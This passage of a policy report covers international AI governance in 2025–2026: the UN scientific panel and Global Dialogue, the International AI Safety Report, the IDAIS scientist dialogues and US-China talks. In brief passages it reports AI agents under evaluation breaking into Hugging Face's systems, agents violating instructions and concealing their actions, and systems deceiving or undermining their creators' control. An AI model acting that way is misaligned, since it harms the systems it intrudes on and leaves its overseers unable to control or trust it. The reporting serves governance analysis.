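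The final wording matters most for the panel. Under the June draft, its members might have argued that the exclusion of military AI applied only to the resolution and that they were free to study autonomous weapons, but they can't argue that now. The boundary is still hard to apply, because a model that finds software flaws is useful to both a bank's security team and a military hacking unit. The panel's first report, for example, covers cyberattacks by criminals.

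Secretary-General António Guterres was less constrained. He renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons when he opened the Geneva meeting, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, by Brookings researchers Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026).

### The United States forces a vote

The agreement of August 2025 did not last. When the General Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the panel's members, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported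 that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

The American delegate objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called both new bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Her objection supports one possible explanation for why the United States refused to sign the Paris summit statement, in which governments had backed the same UN dialogue and panel.

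Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of one member, an expert whom Russia had nominated. Ukraine's delegate said the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. Britain voted for the list and asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted the members to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack skills and equipment) as a "core issue".

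### Two days in Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo, the venue for the 2027 AI summit. Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired it after six months of consultations.

The opening morning was a plenary, a session for all participants together. The panel had an hour to present its report, and governments then had two hours for speeches, according to the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That is enough for about forty delegations at three minutes each. Four thematic discussions followed over the two days:

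- the opportunities and wider effects of AI
- divides between countries in access and capacity
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- human rights, transparency and human oversight

The organisers planned for one government representative and one outside representative to co-chair each theme, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. The first two themes ran at the same time, which was a problem for any delegation with only one AI specialist.

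Published attendance figures vary widely. The co-chairs' summary counts delegations from 163 countries, more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) records that the co-chairs spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries immediately after the meeting. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 170 countries and over 4,200 people. Two other large UN technology events took place in Geneva that week, so the organisations may have counted different groups of people. The summary's figures are the safest to use, because the co-chairs had more time to check them. All of these totals are well above the attendance at Bletchley.

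The United States attended at working level. Tanner and colleagues reported that Katie Strickland, a White House science and technology adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) criticise the "absence" of the United States, but they also describe it as remaining "outside of or peripheral to" the meeting, and "peripheral" is accurate.

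### Why there was no declaration

States had decided the form of the outcome eleven months earlier, in a resolution that provides for a co-chairs' summary but not a negotiated declaration. Two days would have been too short for 163 delegations to negotiate one anyway.

A summary also let the United States take part without having to accept or reject a text, as it had to do in Paris. But a summary does not commit any government to anything.

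### What the summary says about safety

The co-chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh the opportunities against the risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Divides in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
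- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place for cooperation.

None of the four is about the safety of advanced AI. The first includes risk as a condition on the benefits, and the most specific concern about harm is for children. This is a thin result for a meeting that spent nearly three hours on safe and trustworthy AI, going by the length of the United Nations' recording, *Thematic discussion 3*. The day before, the panel had told delegates that no reliable methods existed for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

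The consultations probably explain this. Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Most other groups ranked safety first. Co-chairs looking for agreement among governments would therefore find more of it on capacity-building. This explanation also fits the AI summits, where the focus shifted from frontier risk to access and skills as more countries joined.

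### Criticism from civil society

Five coalitions of civil society groups published a joint assessment on 31 July, hoping to influence the summary. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) welcomed the Dialogue as an important start and praised the co-chairs. But it found that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a voice, that speakers dealt with human rights unevenly, and that outside groups had few chances to talk directly with governments.

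Before the meeting, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) warned against two days of scripted national statements. The thematic sessions had a different format, but the coalitions' complaint suggests that governments and other participants still rarely had real exchanges.

The coalitions wanted the summary to call for "red lines", meaning bans or moratoria on some uses of AI. Their list included biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, systems that enable lethal force, and systems that meaningfully increase the threat from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these is among the four areas of convergence. The four areas do include protection of children, which the coalitions had requested, but Guterres had also proposed a child safety pledge in his opening speech, so its inclusion can't be credited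 to the coalitions alone.

They also made practical requests, such as help with visas, two weeks' notice of changes to speaking panels and stronger links with the AI summits. Governments could accept these with little political difficulty. The co-chairs could adopt most of them on their own, although visas depend on the host country.

Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, make the more basic objection that researchers have already documented most of the harms under discussion and that the UN has no authority to turn talk into enforceable commitments. They do credit the Dialogue with hearing from people whom earlier forums left out, since more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. But they complain that participants rarely identified the companies and governments responsible for the harms, and that warfare and domestic surveillance were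 largely missing. Leaving out domestic surveillance was a choice, because the resolution rules out only the military uses of AI.

Their remedy includes mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines for companies and governments. The Dialogue can't impose either under its present mandate, and states that wanted it to have such powers would need to negotiate a new one, probably against American opposition. The most achievable proposal seems to be for the Dialogue to help regulators with model procurement standards and ways to report incidents, which individual governments could adopt by themselves.

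### New York in May 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are Cha Ji-hoon of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026).

The co-chairs have a harder task than their predecessors. The resolution requires them to consult governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". This will be the first text from the Dialogue that states themselves must accept. If the co-chairs begin from the Geneva summary, capacity-building and child protection are the obvious candidates. An understanding on controlling AI agents would show that the panel's work had influenced governments, because that subject was not among the points of convergence in Geneva.

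The common understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, where the General Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue and the panel continue. The resolution places the review in the Assembly's eighty-second session, which does not open until September 2027, although Tanner and colleagues write that the review coincides with the New York meeting.

Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that the panel has three years, while the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting. The text is a little less clear, because states decided to convene the Dialogue "annually", without an end date, but arranged only the 2026 and 2027 meetings and left the future of both bodies to the review. The panel members' terms run until February 2029, so they have somewhat more protection if the review goes badly.

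### The UN panel's first year

The panel first met in March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. It published a preliminary report on 1 July after a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings.

The report covers both the technology and who controls it. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, yet most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A study the panel cites found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The panel also found that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow their instructions, and evidence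 is accumulating that some already violate them.

The panel describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

On 21 September the panel published its first thematic brief, about an incident that summer in which AI agents being evaluated by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the accompanying statement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected.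 It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against treating uncertainty about whether one will occur as reassurance.

The brief is the best evidence so far that the panel can work quickly and discuss a named company. The panel's procedures help because members may not take instructions from governments, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The staff come from the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and other agencies, but those who help edit and draft the reports answer to the panel on content.

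Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others question the panel's independence in an article that Tanner and colleagues list as "The UN scientific panel on AI’s preliminary report does not establish its independence". Independence is hard to judge from a published report because readers can't see what the members left out. Detailed public procedures of the kind Britain requested would help more than further assurances.

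### The report from Bletchley Park

The International AI Safety Report is narrower in scope. It covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and the methods for managing those risks. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. The nominees comment on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

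The new edition came out on 3 February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit. It found that capabilities had continued to improve rapidly, especially in mathematics and coding, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape* (2026). Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw a large overlap between this edition and the UN panel's report. Both cover labour market disruption, biological risks, threats to individual autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks, and both found gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before releasing a system.

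The table adds the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, for comparison.

| | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them | Britain chose the chair, who leads the writers | Governments elect a bureau of scientists, which selects authors from nominees |
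| Who hosts the staff | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, with help from other agencies | UK AI Security Institute | World Meteorological Organization |
| How governments comment | In meetings with the co-chairs, up to twice a year | Through their nominees on the advisory panel | In writing on drafts, then at an approval meeting |
| Do governments approve the text line by line? | No | No | Yes, for the summary for policymakers |
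| How often it appears | Yearly, with briefs in between | About once a year | A full assessment every five to nine years |

### What government approval would add

In the IPCC's approval meetings, delegates and lead authors go through the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence until no government objects. The lead authors can refuse a change that contradicts the longer report it summarizes. A government that has accepted every sentence finds it hard to dispute the science in later negotiations on emissions. Neither AI report has this advantage, and the UN panel's report includes a disclaimer that its findings represent the views of neither the UN nor any government.

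Approval is only one reason climate assessments are slow. The most recent IPCC cycle ran from 2015 to 2023. If the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it would double two or three times during even one extra year of negotiation, and a report on agents would describe systems that few people still used.

Governments can also use approval to remove content. In 2014, their delegates removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income from an IPCC summary, though the material stayed in the full report. A consensus rule would create a serious risk of this for the UN panel. The United States could have blocked the brief on OpenAI's agents, and China could have blocked findings about its own companies. No published evidence suggests that either government would have done so, but the authors would have had to consider the possibility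 as they wrote.

The UN's present arrangement is a reasonable compromise. Scientists publish without asking governments, and in 2027 governments will negotiate a separate text on priorities. Its weakness is that governments can write that text without accepting, or even mentioning, any of the panel's findings.

### Duplication or a useful check

The two AI reports duplicate each other most on risk. They appeared five months apart, both synthesise existing research, and Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, so their agreement does not amount to two independent confirmations. An error in a widely cited study could easily enter both, and so could one scientist's judgement about which risks deserve the most space.

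The two overlap much less on other subjects. The UN panel's remit includes education, agriculture, culture and the unequal distribution of computing power, while the Safety Report can go further into the technical evidence on general-purpose models. They also differ in political standing. A government that distrusts a report with a British secretariat may listen to a panel whose members the General Assembly appointed, including experts from Russia and Iran, while one that distrusts the UN may prefer the Safety Report.

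To check each other's work properly, the two groups would have to reach their conclusions separately and then explain where they differ. Their rules allow this. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa said that the UN panel required a broad scientific consensus before it included a finding. If the UN panel leaves out a warning that the Safety Report contains, the reason may be that 40 people from 37 countries could not agree on it, and policymakers would benefit from knowing why. Neither group publishes such a comparison. It would also help if the groups had different chairs, because Bengio would otherwise be comparing two pieces of his own work.

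Having two reports also gives governments some protection in case one ends. The General Assembly could end the UN panel's mandate after the review that begins in late 2027. The Safety Report depends on British support and on a series of summits whose hosts have lost interest in safety before. For a government with no AI experts of its own, a second report takes a few days to read, and it would be worth much more than that time if the other one stopped.

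## Unofficial talks between scientists and former officials

Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, also helped found the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). At these closed meetings, scientists from China and the West write joint statements about the extreme risks of AI. They have met five times since October 2023. None of them negotiates for a government, so their statements have no effect until officials or companies use them.

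### Who runs the dialogues

The scientists Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first meeting. Bengio and Yao both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Yao is at Tsinghua University, where Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded an AI institute. FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, organised the event with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

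Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop that meeting and then founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series. The forum began under FAR.AI's legal umbrella and separated from it in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. At least two American foundations have funded it. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $1,167,513, and the Packard Foundation lists $300,000 for 2025 and $150,000 for 2026 in *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. Chinese institutions have helped host the meetings. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were partners for the 2025 meeting.

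People attend by invitation, and IDAIS does not appear to publish selection criteria. Most signatories of its statements are senior computer scientists or AI governance scholars. A few work for companies such as Anthropic, ByteDance and Zhipu AI, and others are former officials, including Mary Robinson, who was President of Ireland, and Fu Ying, who was a Chinese vice foreign minister. Ong Chen Hui, a serving official at Singapore's media and technology regulator, signed the Venice statement in 2024. That meeting counts as Track 1.5 if the term covers any meeting attended by a serving official.

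IDAIS doesn't appear to publish a confidentiality rule either. It releases the statement, the signatories' names and a short account of the topics, but not who argued for what. Other groups disclose less. For example, the Center for Data Innovation released an expert statement from a December 2024 workshop held under the Chatham House Rule without naming any participants. Those experts could speak with little risk, but readers can't tell how much weight their statement deserves. Every IDAIS signatory must be willing to defend the statement in their own country, though it gains authority from having well-known people sign it.

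### Drafting and signing

Meetings last two to four days. In Beijing, the scientists spent the first day on technical risks and possible regulation and finished with a consensus statement. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads. IDAIS, which organised the meeting, reports in *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* that this audience "expressed enthusiasm".

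The Venice meeting followed the same order. Participants wrote the statement in the first half, and former heads of state and other policy experts joined for the second, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The policy experts could therefore discuss the proposals but had little chance to weaken them. Agreeing on a text so quickly probably requires a draft beforehand, though the organisers do not describe one.

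Participants sign as individuals, with their job titles beside their names, and they can attend without signing. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, took part in the Shanghai meeting that his laboratory co-hosted, but he is not listed among the meeting's signatories.

The 31 signatories of the Venice statement include organisers: four Safe AI Forum staff, the head of FAR.AI and the president of the Berggruen Institute, the think tank that co-hosted the meeting. Fewer than 31 of the signatories are therefore independent experts.

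### What the scientists asked for

| Meeting | Signatories | From China | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | Coordinated safety research and regulation; proof of safety before deployment |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | 24 | 13 | Red lines that no AI system may cross |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | 31 | 11 | Emergency preparedness, safety assurance, research on verification |
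| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | 32 | 15 | Mandatory safety tests, verifiable red lines, systems that are safe by design |

The lists give employers but not nationalities, so the third column counts people at Chinese institutions, plus Fu Ying. Most of the others work in the United States, Canada or Britain. Singapore had one signatory in Beijing and two in Venice.

The Ditchley statement came out on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley Park summit, and made broad demands of developers and governments. Bengio wanted developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying" their systems. Russell added that developers who could not demonstrate safety should not build the systems, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

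In Beijing, the scientists set red lines against building AI systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks.

Venice was about institutions. The scientists called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that every country benefits from it whoever pays. They proposed three things:

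- Governments would make emergency preparedness agreements and set up a body to coordinate their safety authorities, which would report incidents and prepare contingency plans.
- Developers would show their own governments that their systems will not cross red lines such as the Beijing ones.
- Researchers would develop ways to verify what developers and governments claim about safety.

The text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests that a state could lose access to markets as a penalty for ignoring global standards. AGORA's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024) notes that the statement also encourages states to set up AI safety institutes.

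The Shanghai statement focused on deception. Its signatories wrote that some systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. They again asked for red lines, and this time also wanted an international body to help verify them.

Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Participants again drafted and signed a statement there, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The statement deals mainly with people who misuse AI. The scientists predicted that even groups outside government with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, by April 2027.

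The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), reads much more like a list of tasks for ministries than the earlier statements do. Governments and developers would agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger tests before release and, if necessary, a delay. They would put these terms into a "legal compact" rather than rely on voluntary promises alone. Leading AI countries, above all the United States and China, would share signs of AI-enabled attacks. Governments would make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen all orders, so that nobody could easily buy the parts of a dangerous pathogen.

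The London statement does not use the words "red lines", and it mentions loss of control only near the end, as a future risk. The most likely reason is that developers had already crossed two of the Beijing lines. The Shanghai signatories reported deceptive behaviour in existing systems, and those in London wrote that some frontier models could already carry out offensive cyber operations. A ban on building such systems was no longer much use, so the scientists turned to limiting who can use them and to defending hospitals, power grids and water supplies. Misuse by terrorists and criminals is also an easier subject politically, because Washington and Beijing can both oppose it without admitting that their own companies are the danger.

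### Two other designs

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its participants include scholars, retired officials and military officers. They can discuss military AI, which the UN's Dialogue and the main summit texts leave out. They do not have to produce a signed declaration at every meeting, so they can spend the time discussing what each side means by a technical term. But outsiders learn little about what the participants agree on. Fu Ying helped start the dialogue on the Chinese side and later signed three IDAIS statements.

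Singapore's government convened the group behind the Singapore Consensus in April 2025. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025) builds on the International AI Safety Report and sets out which technical problems safety researchers should work on. It sorts these into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems after deployment. A second meeting in May 2026 produced a new edition, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), whose contributors include people from Huawei, Fudan University and Japan's AI Safety Institute. The new edition's main purpose is to raise investment in safety research so that the research keeps pace with AI systems.

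A research agenda is easier to agree on than a red line because it doesn't restrict what anyone can build. Huawei, for example, can support better methods for detecting deception without accepting a limit on its own models. The Singapore group also has the support of a government that can fund some of the work, while IDAIS first has to persuade a government.

### How private talks could influence governments

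Unofficial talks let people test an idea with little political risk. If an American official proposed that the US and China inspect each other's data centres, Chinese officials might suspect a trap and members of Congress might call it a concession. If a professor proposes it and the other side objects, neither government has lost anything. The professor also learns whether the other side objects to all inspections or only to foreigners seeing the chips, which is useful to know before officials make a proposal.

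Repeated meetings can also build trust between people who may later advise their governments. Six people signed all four statements from 2023 to 2025: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the governance scholar Gillian Hadfield, and the heads of FAR.AI and the Safe AI Forum. Contact also continues between meetings. Heide led a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua in March 2026, a month before the London meeting.

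The most direct way to get a proposal to officials is to hand them a draft, as the scientists did in Beijing and Shanghai. Other groups take their proposals to events that officials already attend. For example, AI Safety Connect brings policymakers, companies and academics together twice a year alongside the AI summits and the UN General Assembly, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

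### The Pugwash precedent

The Pugwash conferences have brought together scientists from rival nuclear powers since 1957. Noema magazine credits them with influence on the 1963 test ban treaty, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting, so it has an interest in the comparison with Pugwash. The evidence for Pugwash's influence also varies a good deal from treaty to treaty.

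The evidence that unofficial talks influence governments is strongest for the test ban negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to detect underground explosions. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes". By December, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had made the idea part of his negotiating position, offering to accept three stations on Soviet territory. However, the two sides could not agree on inspections, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, so it did not need the stations.

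The talks' influence on missile defence policy is plausible but disputed. American scientists argued at Pugwash in 1964 that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. The Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin rejected this argument when American officials made it in 1967, yet his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty five years later. Contacts between scientists may have helped to change minds in Moscow, but the cost of the defences and the United States' work on its own system may have helped too.

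The claim about the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the weakest. Ireland had been pressing for such an agreement at the UN since 1958, and both superpowers had strong reasons of their own to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

Pugwash's 1995 Nobel Peace Prize recognized its efforts but doesn't establish how much they changed. The AI scientists may also have a harder task than the seismologists, because physicists on both sides knew what an underground explosion was and could measure one. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), James Andrew Lewis, a former American negotiator with China, said in October 2026 that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

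### Traces in official texts

Ya-Qin Zhang, a founder of the IDAIS series, said after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used its statements as a reference for their policies and regulations. He did not identify a specific document. No official text seems to cite an IDAIS statement as the source of its wording, so the public evidence of influence consists of similarities between the statements and official texts.

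In several cases, unofficial talks may have influenced official agreements. The Seoul ministers agreed to identify risk thresholds two months after the Beijing statement, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2023 policies were a more obvious model.

Chinese official language has also moved closer to the scientists' concerns. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) calls for emergency response systems and for AI that "always remains under human control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that President Xi Jinping warned about loss of control at about the same time. General phrases such as "human control" could have come from many sources besides the dialogues, and MIRI, an American research institute, traces the Chinese government's interest in global AI governance back to at least 2017, six years before the first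 dialogue.

The London signatories asked the United States and China to share information about AI-enabled attacks, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face that July probably influenced the agreement more than the signatories' request did.

The movement of people is easier to document. The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues names the three other IDAIS founders, Russell, Yao and Zhang. Heide took part in the 2025 Singapore exchange, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Fynn Heide* (2025). Pan Xudong of Fudan University signed the Shanghai statement before contributing to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Governments might have chosen these prominent specialists anyway.

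Singapore is the most promising place to look for evidence that the dialogues influenced a government. Two Singaporeans signed the Venice statement: Ong, and Kwok-Yan Lam, who headed the country's AI Safety Institute. Seven months later, Singapore's government convened a similar mix of Chinese and Western scientists. The dialogues may have shown the government that the format worked, though Singapore had already held an international AI conference in 2023. Internal planning papers would settle the question. Much of the detailed evidence about Pugwash and Soviet policy came from archives and memoirs that appeared decades later, so the lack of similar evidence for dialogues that began in 2023 is only weak evidence that they had no influence.

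### Objections to the format

The membership is unrepresentative in both geography and opinion. None of the four lists includes anyone from an institution in India, Africa or Latin America, and the participants tend to agree already that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has signed none of the four statements. He has argued that recent security incidents were mainly engineering failures, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Without such a prominent sceptic, the consensus is weaker evidence of what AI scientists in general believe.

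The organisers describe IDAIS as a meeting of leading scientists who want to mitigate extreme risks, so they have never claimed to represent the whole field. The London statement also partly addresses geography by stating that the countries with the most advanced AI bear a "particular responsibility" for coordination. This is reasonable for testing frontier models but less so for attacks on hospitals, which could happen anywhere.

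Open letters attract more people than unofficial talks do. In July 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders issued an appeal called "Pacing the Frontier", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Hinton, called for an international body to oversee containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. But people can sign a letter without talking to anyone who disagrees, and a letter does not show that Chinese and American experts worked out a text together.

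A second objection is that participants cannot speak freely. Two of the Shanghai signatories work at a research academy under China's industry ministry, and several Western ones work for or advise AI companies. The London statement does not cover governments' use of AI in war or American limits on chip exports to China, two of the subjects on which participants would find it hardest to contradict their own side.

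The Shanghai text is the best reply, because its Chinese and Western signatories publicly agreed that existing AI systems sometimes undermine human control, a claim AI companies would be unlikely to welcome. Close ties to a government can also help. Soviet scientists attended Pugwash with official approval, which made Western governments suspicious but gave the scientists a way to reach their own leaders.

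The most serious weakness of these meetings is that nobody at them can commit a government or, in most cases, a company. Zhipu AI's chief executive signed the Beijing statement, and its chief scientist signed the Venice statement, which asked developers to prove that their systems are safe. Yet in December 2025 METR counted Zhipu among the Seoul signatories that had not published a safety framework.

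In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said he did not expect treaties to emerge from the New Delhi summit, but that such events help countries coordinate informally. He was not discussing IDAIS. He also thinks governments will come to want an agreement out of self-interest as evidence of the risks grows. If so, scientists' talks are mainly useful for getting both sides to accept the same evidence sooner.

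Governments still have to take over from unofficial talks at some point, because a professor's signature can't show that China's leaders have given their approval. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, said in October 2026 that an official dialogue matters because it does show their approval.

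## Official talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials have held two known rounds of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Their presidents have also discussed AI at summits. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By early December neither had published any rules for the channel.

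| Meeting | Format | Led by | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials, on AI alone | US: National Security Council and State Department. China: foreign ministry | Exchange of views |
| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Leaders | Biden and Xi | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Leaders | Trump and Xi | Agreement to start talks |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Officials, alongside trade talks | US: Treasury. China: Vice-Premier He Lifeng | Preparation for the summit |
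| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Leaders | Trump and Xi | Agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Leaders | Trump and Xi | No joint text |

### One meeting in Geneva

The two governments recognised the need for formal talks in November 2023 and met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

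Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Chinese agencies for science, economic planning, industry and the internet played supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China seems to have seen the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks. The Americans wanted a specialised channel on risk and national security.

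Accounts differ on what went wrong. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the talks drifted to politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* faults both sides because generalist diplomats and security officials ran the talks and neither team had authority over advanced models. The second account fits the delegates' job titles better. It also implies a harder remedy, since a government can change its delegation in a week but needs much longer to build an office that can both test models and make decisions about them.

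In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 the Asia Society still considered this the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI. It was not a formal agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader made his policy depend on the other's, and that the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

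The Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed in January 2025. The Asia Society mainly blames the channel's staffing, but the new administration might have dropped it even if it had been better staffed.

### The Treasury takes over

The two governments returned to talks partly because of an American AI model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. Trump and Xi agreed to start talks between their governments when they met in Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep such models away from "nonstate actors". China announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States issued no matching statement.

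Officials first planned a meeting on AI alone. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Bessent would lead it and that it would be the first of its kind in Trump's second term. Expectations were low. The analyst Paul Triolo thought the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

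The meeting that China reported took place in New York on 20 September, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, mainly for economic and trade talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in a single sentence at the end. The officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. It isn't clear whether AI had its own session, and neither side has announced an agreed definition of a frontier model.

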